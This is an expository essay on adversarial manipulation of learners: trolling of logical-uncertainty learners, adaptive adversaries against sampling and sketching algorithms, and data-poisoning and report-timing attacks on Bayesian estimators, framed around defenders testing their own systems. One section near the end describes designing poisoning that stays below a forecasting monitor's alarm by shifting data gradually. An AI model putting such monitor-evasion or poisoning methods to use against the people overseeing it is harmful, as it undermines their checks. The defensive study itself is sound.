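Each announcement multiplies the odds on x by the probability that the learner, assuming x, gave to the new theorem. A learner that has spotted the pattern will bring these probabilities close to one, but they can approach one too slowly to keep the odds from falling toward zero. If they are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, the odds fall to a hundredth of their starting value after 99 announcements, even though the last probability is 0.99.

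To stop the odds from falling to zero, the learner would have to give a positive probability, assuming x, to all the theorems of PA being true together. We could then sample answers to every question in arithmetic from the learner's beliefs, one after another, with a positive chance that the whole set is consistent with PA. No computer program can do this, even with access to random numbers. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) studies collections that randomised programs cannot hit in this sense, and discusses the consistent completions of PA.

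This result also shows that the attack is much easier to carry out with a fixed list. Garrabrant's troll is an adaptive adversary that has to calculate the learner's probabilities before each announcement. The troll with the fixed list can be oblivious, meaning that it needs no knowledge of the learner, and it may have far less computing power. It can even drive the learner's belief in a theorem towards zero, as long as nobody announces that theorem.

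A fast learner can defend itself by proving theorems before the troll announces them, so that the announcements contain nothing new. However, it must choose its own search order. If it searches wherever it expects the troll to go next, the troll still controls the order. Demski worried more about the learner's own search than about outsiders, because a theorem-prover might produce results in a misleading order even without an adversary.

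### A learner that keeps a floor under each belief

Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian learner whose beliefs no troll can push without limit. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the construction, which models the sequence of announcements as well as whether the statements are true.

The learner starts with a distribution μ that gives every statement positive weight. It models what people will announce as an endless list, made by drawing statements from μ one at a time and rejecting any that contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Its belief in x is the probability that x appears anywhere on the list. When it hears a statement s, it conditions on "s came next on the list", and not only on "s is true".

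As long as the earlier announcements have not settled x by those same rules, x could be the very next statement drawn, and so could its negation. The learner's belief therefore always satisfies

μ(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 1 − μ(not x)

Suppose μ gives x and "not x" a weight of 10% each, and divides almost all of the rest equally among ten other statements and their negations. Eisenstat's learner starts with a belief in x of about 0.5. A troll then announces that x implies each of the ten statements. A learner that treated all eleven statements as independent, with a probability of 0.5 each, would lower its belief in x to 0.001. Eisenstat's learner lowers its belief to about 0.18, and no further announcements can take it below 0.1 unless they refute x.

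The construction keeps Bayes' rule and all three assumptions of Garrabrant's proof, except that a program can only approximate the probabilities, though to any desired accuracy. The proof doesn't apply to the construction because it updates on a different event. Grünwald and Halpern's sophisticated space makes the same change for selective reports.

The learner's beliefs also converge, whatever order the troll chooses. Suppose x has a weight of 0.1 and no announcement ever settles it. We can choose a finite set of statements that includes x and its negation and carries 99.9% of the weight of μ. Under the learner's model, there is then at least a 99% chance that future draws will settle x before they reach any statement outside the set. A finite set allows only finitely many combinations of true and false, so after some date the announcements will rule out no more combinations. From then on,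 new announcements can move the belief in x by only about one percentage point. A larger set makes this movement as small as we like.

The announcements eventually rule out the same combinations in any order, so the final beliefs depend only on which statements people announce. This extends order invariance to an endless stream. If the stream eventually includes every theorem of PA, the final beliefs are consistent with PA. This does not contradict the earlier impossibility result, because the learner only approaches these beliefs and no program can calculate them.

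Convergence does not protect a belief that someone reads early, since the troll can still move it anywhere between the floor and ceiling that the announcements allow. The weights in μ must add up to one, so at most 50 questions can have both a floor of at least 1% and a ceiling of at most 99%. A defender would have to decide in advance which questions matter most.

### The cost of a fixed model of the reporter

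Eisenstat's learner assumes that future announcements will always come from μ, subject to consistency. Even after a thousand implications aimed at x, it does not expect another. It also cannot learn that a source is reliable enough to believe before its claims have been checked. The floor exists because the learner always assigns some probability to x being announced next, so a version that learned from experience could lose this protection.

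In 2020 Demski proved that this conflict is hard to avoid. Consider a learner that hears an endless series of mathematical claims and satisfies four conditions:

1. A program can calculate its beliefs.
2. It gives some positive probability to every computable list of claims that the speaker might make.
3. It believes that the speaker is honest, so it is at least as confident in a statement as it is that the speaker will make it.
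4. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than one.

Suppose the speaker lists all the theorems of PA in a computable order. The learner gave this list a positive probability at the start, and its predictions keep coming true, so Bayes' rule eventually raises the list's probability above 1/2. The third condition then implies that the learner gives every theorem a probability above 1/2, including those the speaker has not yet reached. The fourth implies that it gives every refutable statement a probability below 1/2. Its beliefs therefore separate theorems from refutable statements. No program can do this, so the four conditions cannot hold together.

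Each condition looks desirable in a learner that faces selective evidence. Eisenstat's learner does not meet the second, because its model gives a probability of zero to any particular endless list. One reader objected that the difficulty lies in reasoning about everything a never-ending process will produce, and has little to do with honesty or selection. Demski largely accepted this, and agreed that the theorem is better understood as a limit on how far anyone can extend Eisenstat's method. It does not show that modelling a reporter fails in ordinary problems. The buyer who receives test results from a laboratory can list every possible report and work out what each implies, but a learner that hears mathematical claims cannot.

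*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, written two years before Demski's theorem, argued that a learner can do without the second condition. We can trust a reliable source without knowing what it will say, so the learner could learn rules such as "this source never makes a false claim" instead of predicting whole lists. In the proposed method, the learner draws random programs and uses each as a candidate rule that accepts or rejects the next statement. It discards a program that takes too long, rejects something people have announced, or rejects both a statement and its negation. Rules that hold in reality should survive and shape the learner's expectations.

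The proposal gives informal arguments for these properties, not proofs, and an update to it describes a flaw. A useful rule can eventually reject both a statement and its negation. The learner predicts this and becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will one day stop applying. It is also unclear how the method could predict when a statement will be announced, rather than whether it is true.

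Logical induction avoids the conflict by giving up exact Bayesian updating. Garrabrant and colleagues treat beliefs as prices in a market and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If the price of x kept swinging between two levels, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high, so the beliefs must converge. The method also learns patterns among theorems long before anyone proves them. But its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It therefore offers little protection to someone who has to act on a belief by a certain date.

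## Guarantees against an adversary that reacts to the learner

Even an oblivious troll, which does not react to the learner, can do unlimited damage to some learners that reason about mathematics. With ordinary data, an attack may work only if the adversary can react. Computer scientists have worked out how much extra data a learner needs to withstand an adversary that does react.

### Choosing the next item after seeing the sample

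A learner that cannot store a whole stream often keeps a random sample of it. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, treat this as a game in which an adversary sends items one at a time and the learner keeps each one with some probability. Before choosing the next item, the adversary sees what the learner has kept.

Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary sends 0.5 first. If the learner keeps it, the adversary makes every later number higher, and otherwise it makes every later number lower. The adversary then sends the midpoint of the remaining range and applies the same rule. If the learner keeps only the first and fourth of five numbers, the stream is 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625, 0.59375, and the sample consists of the two smallest numbers.

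The same thing happens with a stream of any length, so the median of the sample can be far below the median of the stream. An oblivious adversary can't cause this, because it has to choose the whole stream before the first coin toss.

The adversary in this game invents its numbers, but an adversary that controls only timing must choose from a stock of genuine reports. Each report it releases halves the number it can still use, so with a million reports of different values, it runs out after releasing about 20. It also has to withhold all the others until after the reading time.

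If the adversary must deliver its whole stock by the end of the stream, reordering alone gains it nothing at that point. The learner tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each report after the adversary has picked it, so every report has the same independent chance of being kept, whatever the order. Once everything has arrived, the kept reports are an ordinary random sample of the stock. Reordering can still distort what the learner has received at an earlier reading time.

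### Why a proof for fixed streams can fail

To say how large a sample must be, we need a list of yes-or-no questions about the items, such as "is the value at most b?" for every b. A sample is accurate to within ε if, for every question on the list, the share of "yes" answers in the sample is within ε of the share in the stream. Accuracy on the questions about b also makes the sample's median and other percentiles reliable.

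The usual proof for a fixed stream first shows that a large random sample is very unlikely to be off by more than ε on a given question. It then adds these small probabilities over all the questions. There may be infinitely many questions, but many give identical answers on a given stream. For example, "at most b" can divide n different numbers in only n + 1 ways, so the sum needs only n + 1 terms.

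The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of items for which the questions can produce every possible pattern of answers. It limits how many patterns the questions can produce on a fixed stream, and so how large the sample must be. The questions about b have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can give "yes" for the larger of two numbers and "no" for the smaller.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, explain why this proof fails when the stream depends on the sample. The list of patterns then depends on the sample too, so there is no fixed list of probabilities to add up.

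Ben-Eliezer and Yogev avoid the problem by adding up the failure probabilities over the questions themselves. The argument for a single question still works, because the expected change in the sampling error is zero at every step. Suppose the learner keeps each item with probability 1/10 and counts each kept item as ten. A new item with the answer "yes" raises the true count by one, and it raises the estimated count by ten with probability 1/10, or one on average. The adversary picks the item before the learner randomly decides whether to keep it, so the adversary can't bias the error in either direction.

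They also analyse reservoir sampling, which always holds k items and replaces old ones at random so that every position in the stream so far is equally likely to be represented. Its sample is accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, if

k ≥ 2 · (ln |R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

where |R| is the number of questions. For values from 1 to 1,000, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, a sample of 2,120 is enough. A million possible values would require 3,501. The length of the stream makes no difference.

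This guarantee applies at the end of the stream. A slightly larger reservoir, whose size grows only with ln ln n for a stream of n items, is accurate throughout the stream with the same probability. The guarantee is then anytime-valid and holds even if the adversary chooses when the sample is read. Tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each item can't achieve this, because the sample may still be empty after the first few items.

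An improved version of the halving attack shows that the number of questions matters. For some lists with a VC dimension of 1, a reservoir of fewer than about (ln |R|)/(ln n) items is not safe. But for a stream of 1,000 items, the theorem requires more than 10¹²⁴ possible values, far more than any stock of genuine reports could contain. The result is therefore relevant to an adversary who can invent data, and much less to one who controls only timing.

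### The dimension that replaces VC dimension

Alon and colleagues identify exactly which lists of questions allow a fixed sample size to work against an adaptive adversary on streams of any length. The answer depends on the list's Littlestone dimension, which is defined using trees that have an item at each branching point, with one branch for "yes" and one for "no". The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which, for every path, some question on the list gives the answers along that path.

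If all the branching points at the same level had to hold the same item, this would be the VC dimension. An adaptive adversary can send different items after different outcomes, so it can use the whole tree. The halving attack follows a path down such a tree, and the learner's coin determines which branch it takes at each point.

Two lists with the same VC dimension can therefore differ greatly in the protection they give against an adaptive adversary. Both "is the value at most b?" and "is the value exactly b?" have a VC dimension of 1. The first list has a Littlestone dimension of 19 with a million possible values, and an infinite one with unlimited decimal places. The second has a Littlestone dimension of 1 for any number of values, because a single "yes" identifies the question.

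The sample size that suffices is, up to a constant,

(D + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where D is the Littlestone dimension. A learner that only needs to know how common each exact value is can use a sample of fixed size even if the list of possible values is infinite. For percentiles, rounding helps. With 1,000 levels instead of a million, D falls from 19 to 9.

Both sampling theorems allow the adversary to send any items it likes, so they also cover an adversary that can only choose when to deliver genuine reports. But they compare the sample only with the stream the learner received. If a laboratory delivers its passing results and withholds its failing ones, the sample will accurately represent a stream that is biased toward passes.

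### Retiring a copy once its answer is public

Many streaming programs keep a sketch, a small randomised summary, instead of a sample. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) surveys what happens when an adversary sees only the sketch's published answers and uses them to choose the next item.

One classic sketch estimates the sum of the squares of how often each item has appeared. In its simplest form, the learner secretly assigns a sign, +1 or −1, to each product a shop sells, adds the product's sign to a counter at every sale, and publishes the square of the counter. If the sales don't depend on the signs, the estimate is right on average.

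An adversary can learn whether products A and B have the same sign by placing one order for each. The sketch then gives 4 if the signs agree and 0 if they differ. If they differ, the adversary keeps ordering both products in equal numbers. After 1,000 sales of each, the correct answer is two million, but the sketch still gives 0. Practical versions average many such counters, but Woodruff and Zhou show that adaptive adversaries can defeat those as well.

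A general repair, called sketch switching, uses several independent copies with different secret signs:

1. Every item goes to all the copies, but only one copy is active.
2. The learner keeps publishing the same number as long as the active copy's estimate stays close to it.
3. When the estimate moves away by more than half of the permitted error, the learner publishes the new estimate and retires that copy for good. The next copy becomes active.

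While the published number stays the same, the adversary learns nothing that would change which items it sends next. The stream is therefore effectively fixed for the active copy, and the ordinary proof applies. Once the learner publishes that copy's estimate, the adversary may be able to work out some of the copy's signs, but the learner no longer uses that copy.

The learner needs one copy for each time the true answer can change noticeably. If the answer can only grow, from 1 to a million, and the permitted error is 10%, the theorem requires about 1,100 copies. Newer methods avoid most of this overhead for several common problems, including the sum of squares.

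An answer that can go down as well as up may change far more often than one that can only go up, which matters for a randomised approximation to a Bayesian estimator. After 1,000 coin tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, moving the estimated share of heads to 0.6 takes 250 more heads, and later swings of this size take longer still. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a few reports are always enough, so an adversary who controls the stream could keep swinging the estimate until the learner had used up every copy.

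Woodruff and Zhou describe the same difficulty for streams that allow deletions, where linear sketches, the standard tool, need far more memory to withstand an adaptive adversary. The survey also presents a method that estimates the sum of squares with little memory despite deletions, so the difficulty can be overcome in at least one case.

Sketch switching removes only the advantage an adversary gains by reacting to the learner. It assumes that each copy would very probably be accurate throughout any fixed stream. The learner that drops improbable candidates fails when ten heads arrive before ten tails, and all its copies would fail too. Exact updating of the coin's two counts needs no copies, because it uses no secret random choices. As Ben-Eliezer and Yogev point out, a deterministic method that is accurate on every fixed stream is also accurate against an adaptive adversary.

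### Withholding reports after seeing which ones matter

Sampling and sketching fail when the adversary learns about the program's random choices. An adversary can also react to randomness in the data, and can then benefit from withholding reports even if the learner stores everything.

Suppose a city wants to know how many taxis it has, and observers report the number plates of 1,000 passing taxis. If there are 10,000 taxis, each equally likely to pass, about 48 reports will repeat an earlier plate. Repeats are the main evidence about the size of the fleet, because a larger fleet would produce fewer. An adaptive adversary can withhold every report whose plate has already reached the learner, without knowing which reports will come later. It withholds fewer than 5% of the reports, and those it passes on are all genuine. A naive learner then receives about 950 plates with no repeats. With 10,000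 taxis, the probability of this would be less than one in 10²⁰, so the learner concludes that the fleet is much larger.

An oblivious adversary has to commit to a rule such as "never report these 500 taxis". Such a rule concentrates the reports on fewer taxis, which makes repeats more common. No rule of this kind can bring the expected number of matching pairs among 950 reports below about 45.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that if there could be up to m taxis and an oblivious adversary withholds a share of the reports, about √m reports are enough to estimate the true number of taxis to within a constant factor. Against an adaptive adversary, the learner needs about m reports. Both figures ignore logarithmic factors.

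The title of the paper nevertheless calls the two kinds of adversary equivalent. The paper's main result is that a learner can always cancel the advantage an adversary gains by adapting if it collects more data and then analyses a small random part of it. The learner must select that part after the adversary has acted. With 10,000 taxi reports instead of 1,000, about 3,700 repeat an earlier plate, and an adversary who can withhold 5% of the reports can remove only 500 of those repeats. A random selection of 1,000 reports will then still contain plenty of repeats.

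In 2022, Blanc, Lange, Malik and Tan conjectured that the equivalence holds in general. According to Blanc and Valiant, the four proved it in two special cases, when the adversary only adds data and when the learner belongs to a restricted class called statistical query algorithms. The new theorem covers any learner, and also adversaries that delete or alter data.

The proof must account for adaptive strategies that no single fixed rule can reproduce. Suppose an adaptive adversary may alter half of a series of fair coin tosses. After seeing them, it changes every toss that landed on the rarer side, so the learner receives either all heads or all tails. An oblivious adversary can't produce this mixture with one rule, but it can choose a rule that always gives heads or one that always gives tails. At least one of those rules will cause any given mistake by the learner at least as often as the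 adaptive strategy does. Blanc and Valiant prove that, after random selection, every adaptive strategy is close to a random choice between oblivious ones.

The price can be very high. If a method needs n reports against an oblivious adversary, the theorem asks for a number proportional to

n⁴ · (ln c)² / ε⁴

where c is the number of things the adversary could do with each report, and ε is the permitted difference in the probability of any outcome. An adversary that can only deliver or withhold has c = 2. For n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about half a trillion reports, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also assumes that the reports are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that the adversary can corrupt only a limited share of them. It therefore does not cover an estimator that tracks a changing quantity.

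### A test for which reacting costs more

In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found a large gap between the two kinds of adversary in a standard problem. The learner receives lists of d measurements with Gaussian noise, and an adversary has corrupted a share ε of the lists. The learner must decide whether the vector of true averages is zero or at least a distance α from zero.

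Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of lists needed against an adaptive adversary is the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴. Against an oblivious adversary, it is the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴, and the smaller of (dε)^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α². With d = 1,000,000 measurements per list, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these formulas give about a million lists against the adaptive adversary and 215,000 against the oblivious one.

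| Task | What the adversary does | Reports needed if it is oblivious | Reports needed if it is adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a million averages to within a distance of 0.1 | Alters 1% | 100 million | 100 million |
| Test whether those averages are all zero | Alters 1% | 215,000 | 1 million |
| Estimate the number of taxis, up to a million | Withholds a fixed share | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Any task that needs n reports against an oblivious adversary | Alters, adds or withholds a fixed share | n | At most about n⁴, for a fixed permitted difference |

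The figures in the table leave out constants and logarithmic factors. They are consistent with each other because Blanc and Valiant count two adversaries as equivalent if the second requires at most polynomially more data than the first. The gap that Canonne and colleagues found and the larger gap in the taxi problem are both polynomial. The taxi problem shows that a general method must sometimes increase the number of reports from n to about n², while the theorem guarantees that about n⁴ is enough.

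The allowance also depends on how many options the adversary has for each report. If it can invent values from an infinite range, the theorem's bound becomes infinite. Blanc and Valiant cite a 2025 construction in which a finite number of reports is enough against an oblivious adversary that adds data, but no finite number is enough against an adaptive one. An adversary that only withholds has two options per report, so timing alone can't produce such a gap.

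For the test of averages, the gap remains when the adaptive adversary can only add invented lists. Adding invented lists is tampering, so the result isn't evidence about timing. The gap may also matter less in practice than the table suggests. The method that needs only 215,000 lists takes too much computation to be practical, and Canonne and colleagues give strong evidence that every fast method needs about as many lists against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one. A learner limited to fast methods would therefore save few lists by hiding its data from the adversary.

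### Prolonging a sequential test

An adversary may want only to delay a decision. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022) studies a learner that collects reports until it can choose between several hypotheses with a small enough chance of error. The learner decides when to stop, unlike in the drug trial, where the company did. The adversary knows which hypothesis is true and alters the reports to prolong the test.

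Suppose the learner has to decide whether a factory's parts pass 70% or 30% of the time, with an error probability of about 0.001. Wald's classical approximation for the average number of reports needed is roughly ln(1/0.001) divided by the average evidence per report, or about 20. The adversary can lower a good factory's reported pass rate to 60% by turning one in seven of its passes into failures, and raise a bad factory's to 40% by turning one in seven of its failures into passes. A learner that allows for this has to distinguish 60% from 40%, which takes about 85 reports on average.

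The adversary has altered only one result in ten. To get the same pass rates by withholding genuine reports, it would have to withhold a quarter of them, and the factory would need to test about 114 parts for 85 reports to get through. Withholding is less efficient than tampering here, and a learner can also notice the missing reports if it knows how many parts the factory has tested.

Pan and colleagues study a setting in which both sides know the possible distributions, and the learner knows the limit on how far the adversary can shift them. They derive a strategy for each side, and the two form an equilibrium as the permitted error probability approaches zero, meaning that neither side can then do better by changing its strategy alone. They also show that the learner can do better if the adversary doesn't know which hypothesis is true.

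The adversary in this game reacts to the truth, but not to the progress of the test. It applies the same random alteration to every report and delivers them all on time. The equilibrium therefore provides no guarantee against an adversary that watches the learner's odds and holds back a few decisive reports whenever a decision is close.

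## Computing the worst timing for a given estimator

Equilibria and sample-size theorems apply to whole classes of learners and adversaries. Someone running a particular estimator can often learn more by replaying past data with different timings and finding the one that does the most damage.

### Replaying an honest log

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a log of reports that nobody has interfered with, including each report's value and the date on which it arrived.
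2. Write down the timings that an adversary could produce within its budget, for example "up to five reports, each up to a week late".
3. Run the estimator on the log under each timing, and record the posterior and the decision at the reading time.
4. Find the timing that moves the posterior or the decision most, and the smallest budget that changes the decision.

With only 20 test results, ten passes and ten failures, the buyer's case can be searched by hand. If the laboratory withholds k failures until after the reading time, a buyer with a flat prior has a Beta(11, 11 − k) posterior, with mean 11/(22 − k). Suppose the buyer places an order if the mean is at least 0.6.

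| Failures withheld | Posterior mean | Belief that θ exceeds 1/2 | Does the buyer order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | No |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.588 | No |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.676 | No |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.760 | No |
| 4 | 0.611 | 0.834 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.895 | Yes |

Withholding a fourth failure changes the decision. The search has to try only six cases because all failures have the same effect on the posterior.

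A maximum delay limits the adversary further. Suppose one report is due each day, passes and failures alternate starting with a pass, and the buyer decides at the end of day 20. If the laboratory can delay a report by at most seven days, only reports due on day 14 or later can miss the decision. Four of them are failures, which is just enough for the attack to succeed. With a limit of six days, only three failures can miss the decision and the mean reaches only 0.579, so a buyer who can enforce that limit is safe from this attack.

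The search should also cover every reading time that the adversary could bring about. If the laboratory could get the buyer to decide on day 11, even a four-day limit would be too long. Six passes and five failures are due by then, and the laboratory could withhold the failures from days 8 and 10. The buyer's posterior would then be Beta(7, 4), with a mean of 0.636. If the buyer decided on day 20 under the same limit, the laboratory could raise the mean only to 0.55.

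### Ranking reports by their influence

Trying every timing soon becomes impractical. For example, there are about 10¹⁷ ways to withhold seven reports out of 919. A faster method estimates how much each report affects the estimate and starts with the most influential ones.

Give each report xᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 1 if the report arrives in time and 0 if it does not. Let h(θ) be the quantity of interest, such as θ itself. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, prove that the posterior average of h changes with the weight at the rate

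dE[h(θ)] / dwᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log p(xᵢ | θ))

where the average and the covariance are both over the current posterior. Raising wᵢ slightly makes the posterior denser wherever the report's log-likelihood is above its posterior average, and thinner wherever it is below. The average of h rises if h tends to be high in the places that become denser, which is what a positive covariance means.

This makes the ranking easy to compute for any estimator that can draw samples from its posterior. The defender draws a few thousand values of θ, calculates h and the log-likelihood of every report at each value, and uses these same draws to estimate all the covariances. Withholding a report changes the average of h by roughly minus its covariance, so an adversary who wants a high average would start by withholding the reports with the most negative covariances.

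In the 20-test example, withholding four failures is enough to make the buyer order, but this estimate implies that the laboratory would need to withhold five. The covariance between θ and log(1 − θ) is −11/22², or −0.0227, so the estimated mean after withholding four is only 0.591. The estimate is too low because each withheld failure makes the remaining ones more influential. If the defender recalculates the covariance after each withheld failure, the estimate for four is 0.606, which is high enough for the buyer to order.

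Statisticians also use similar rankings when there is no adversary. Naveiro and colleagues explain that Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed one to find how few observations an analyst would have to drop to reverse a conclusion, and that Nguyen and others extended it to posteriors computed by sampling. When an attacker can only delete observations and wants to move a single posterior average, a ranking computed once from the clean data is essentially the same as theirs.

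The defender can also use the covariances to estimate a harmful order for an exact estimator with a forgetting factor. With a factor of 0.9, moving a report from the first of 20 places to the last raises its weight from 0.14 to 1, which changes the average of h by about 0.86 times the report's covariance. The worst order therefore roughly sorts the reports by covariance, with the one most favourable to the adversary last. This shortcut doesn't work for a learner that drops candidates or otherwise approximates its posterior at each step, so the defender has to replay whole sequences, as in the shuffle test.

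### How few reports can reverse a decision

Experiments on real data give an idea of the budgets involved. Only the deletions in them count as timing attacks.

| Data | Study | Attacker's changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit trial in Mexico | Carreau and colleagues | Deleted or copied, 20 changes to 16,560 records | The estimated effect of loans on profit rose from −4.71 to 6.28 |
| Boston house prices | Carreau and colleagues | Deleted or copied, 30 changes to 404 records | The coefficient for the number of rooms fell from 3.2 to 0.8 |
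| Soil samples near the river Meuse | Naveiro and colleagues | Deleted 20 of 152 | The estimated effect of flooding on zinc fell from 0.42 to 0.05 |
| Radon in Minnesota homes | Naveiro and colleagues | Deleted 7 of 919 | The best action for a new home changed from remediation to doing nothing |

The evidence was already weak in the microcredit study, where the result looks the most alarming. The attacker changed only 0.12% of the records, and the 95% interval for the effect ended up just above zero, but the original estimate was less than one posterior standard deviation from zero, so even its sign was uncertain. An attacker who could only withhold records might also need to withhold more than 20. In the soil survey, the original estimate was more than three standard deviations from zero, and the attacker had to delete 13% of the samples to nearly cancel it.

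In the radon example, a regulator has to decide whether to require work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and the expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188 when estimated from all the data. The attacker may delete data only on homes in other counties. These deletions still affect the Lake County estimate because the model is hierarchical, meaning that each county's estimate depends partly on data from the others. Deleting seven homes in five counties lowers the expected health cost in Lake County to 1,976, which is less than the cost of the work. A defender who guards only Lake County's records would miss this attack.

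Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because its margin was small, so seven deletions is not a typical number. With six deletions, their search lowered the expected health cost to the 2,000 threshold but not below it.

Collecting more data is a poor defence against an adversary who can withhold a fixed share of it, because the learner becomes more confident while the bias stays the same. Suppose a learner averages readings whose noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary withholds the lowest 1%. This raises the average by about 0.027, however many readings there are. With 100 readings, the shift is about a quarter of the posterior standard deviation, but with a million readings it is 27 posterior standard deviations.

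Reducing noise does weaken the attack. Carreau and colleagues simulated 100 observations from a line with a slope of 0.3 and allowed the attacker ten changes. The attack had little effect when the noise was small, but it lowered the estimated slope to about 0.05 when the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Noisy data contain more outliers, and removing or copying an outlier moves the estimate further.

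Hiding the prior from the adversary does little to protect the learner. In the house-price data, attacks computed with one prior and used against a learner with another still reduced the rooms coefficient from above 3 to between 0.5 and 0.9. A very confident prior centred on 3 worked better, keeping the coefficient between 1.4 and 1.6, but confident priors also resist honest evidence.

### Choosing what the search should look for

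A search can miss a dangerous report if its objective differs from the adversary's. Carreau and colleagues set a target for the whole posterior. When they allowed a single deletion in the microcredit data, their search moved the estimated effect only from −4.71 to −3.67. Deleting an extreme outlier would have raised the estimate much more, but it would also have changed the estimated noise, which the target kept near its original value. The search did delete the outlier when the target for the effect was more extreme. An adversary who cares only about the effect would delete it without needing a more extreme target.

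Naveiro and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the attacker target only selected posterior averages. A choice between two actions depends on one such average, that of the difference between their utilities, so a defender can use this difference as h in the influence ranking. In the radon example, h is the health cost of doing nothing minus the 2,000 cost of remediation, and the attack succeeds when the average of h falls below zero.

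An adversary may also want to make the learner less certain, for example to delay a decision. In a simulated regression with 200 observations, Naveiro and colleagues raised the posterior variance of one coefficient from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28, while its mean stayed within about 0.15 of the original value. This is an extreme case because the attack needed up to 100 changes, including copies, but a defender who checks only for shifts in the mean would miss it.

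For some decisions, the search must look for errors in both directions. *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems* (2020) considers a car that uses a Kalman filter to combine camera and radar data about the vehicle ahead. A warning system turns the filter's predictions into green, yellow or red alerts. The attacker wants either to suppress red alerts when a collision is imminent or to cause them when the road is safe, so that the driver brakes and may be hit from behind. These attacks alter readings at chosen times rather than delay them, but a search over delays needs the same two goals. It should also concentrate on the seconds before a possible collision, since a red alert is useless if it comes too late for the driver to brake.

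### Deciding on each report before seeing the next

An adversary who searches a finished log has hindsight. Hindsight makes no difference in the 20-test example, because the laboratory can withhold each failure as it occurs until its budget runs out. It matters more when some reports are more influential than others.

Suppose a learner averages a set of readings, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An adversary who wants a high average must hold back exactly one of ten readings. If it could see all ten before choosing, it would hold back the lowest, which is 9.1 on average, and the other nine would average 54.5.

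An adversary without hindsight can find its best strategy by working backwards. If it reaches the last reading without having held one back, it must hold back that one, which averages 50. It should therefore hold back the ninth reading if that is below 50. The value held back from the last two then averages 37.5, so the adversary should hold back the eighth reading if that is below 37.5, and so on back to the first reading, where the cutoff is 15. With this strategy, the value held back averages 13.9 and the other nine readings average 54.0, which makes the bias only about an eighth smaller than it would be with hindsight.

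Engineers call these optimal control problems. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) uses control theory to plan attacks on a learner that updates after each data item. At each step, the attacker sees the learner's current model and the next item, then chooses what to replace the item with. The attacker incurs one penalty for the size of the change and another that depends on how far the learner's model is from what the attacker wants. The best attack minimizes the expected total penalty, with later penalties counting for less.

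To apply this method to timing attacks, a defender would let the simulated adversary deliver or hold each report instead of changing it. The adversary would also have to track the reports it is holding, its remaining budget and the time left until somebody reads the posterior.

A real attacker does not know the distribution of future data, so Zhang and colleagues have theirs estimate it from the items seen so far. The attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next item arrives. In their experiments, these attacks were close to the best possible. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) found that attacks designed for a stream did much better than attacks that did not account for data arriving one item at a time.

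Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the attacker loses by not knowing the distribution, but the limit is loose. Suppose there are only two possible items, such as pass and fail, and costs count 10% less with each step. The attacker then needs about 82,000 observations before the theorem guarantees, with 95% probability, a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible total cost. The experiments are better evidence that attackers can succeed without hindsight. A defender can run an exact search over a finished log to find an upper limit on what a live attacker with the same budget could have done to that log.

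### Looking for attacks that a monitor would miss

If the estimator has an alarm, the defender needs to know which attacks would set it off. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* includes the alarm in the search. Its forecaster compares the model with an alternative after every observation. Let Hₜ be the probability that the model gave to the observation at time t, divided by the probability that the alternative gave to it. The monitor calculates

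Vₜ = Hₜ · min(1, Vₜ₋₁)

and raises an alarm if Vₜ falls below a set level. A run of slightly poor predictions can therefore trigger it. Starting from 1, five observations in a row with a ratio of 0.6 bring V down to 0.08.

In one experiment, a supermarket forecasts sales to decide how much of a product to stock for the weekend. With the true sales figures, the best stock is 136 units. An attacker who can falsify the last three weeks of figures wants to lower the stock to 116 or less. The attack that made the smallest overall change to the figures would have triggered the alarm. A second attack, chosen to keep the lowest value of V as high as possible, also brought the stock down to 116. It reduced the weekend figures gradually over the three weeks, so the model adapted to them and the alarm did not go off.

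The other experiment concerns an advertisement that pays for itself if about 105 people visit a web page. The forecast was about 80. By adding a few fake visits in each of the last 20 periods before the decision, the attacker raised the forecast above 105 without triggering the alarm.

In both attacks, a fully informed insider times the tampering, but the method also applies to timing attacks. A defender can search for the most harmful timing overall, then for the most harmful timing that does not trigger the alarm. The difference in damage shows how much protection the alarm gives.

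### What the search can miss

Finding a harmful timing proves that the estimator is vulnerable, but finding none proves little unless the search tried every possible timing. Most practical methods are heuristics, which can miss harmful timings.

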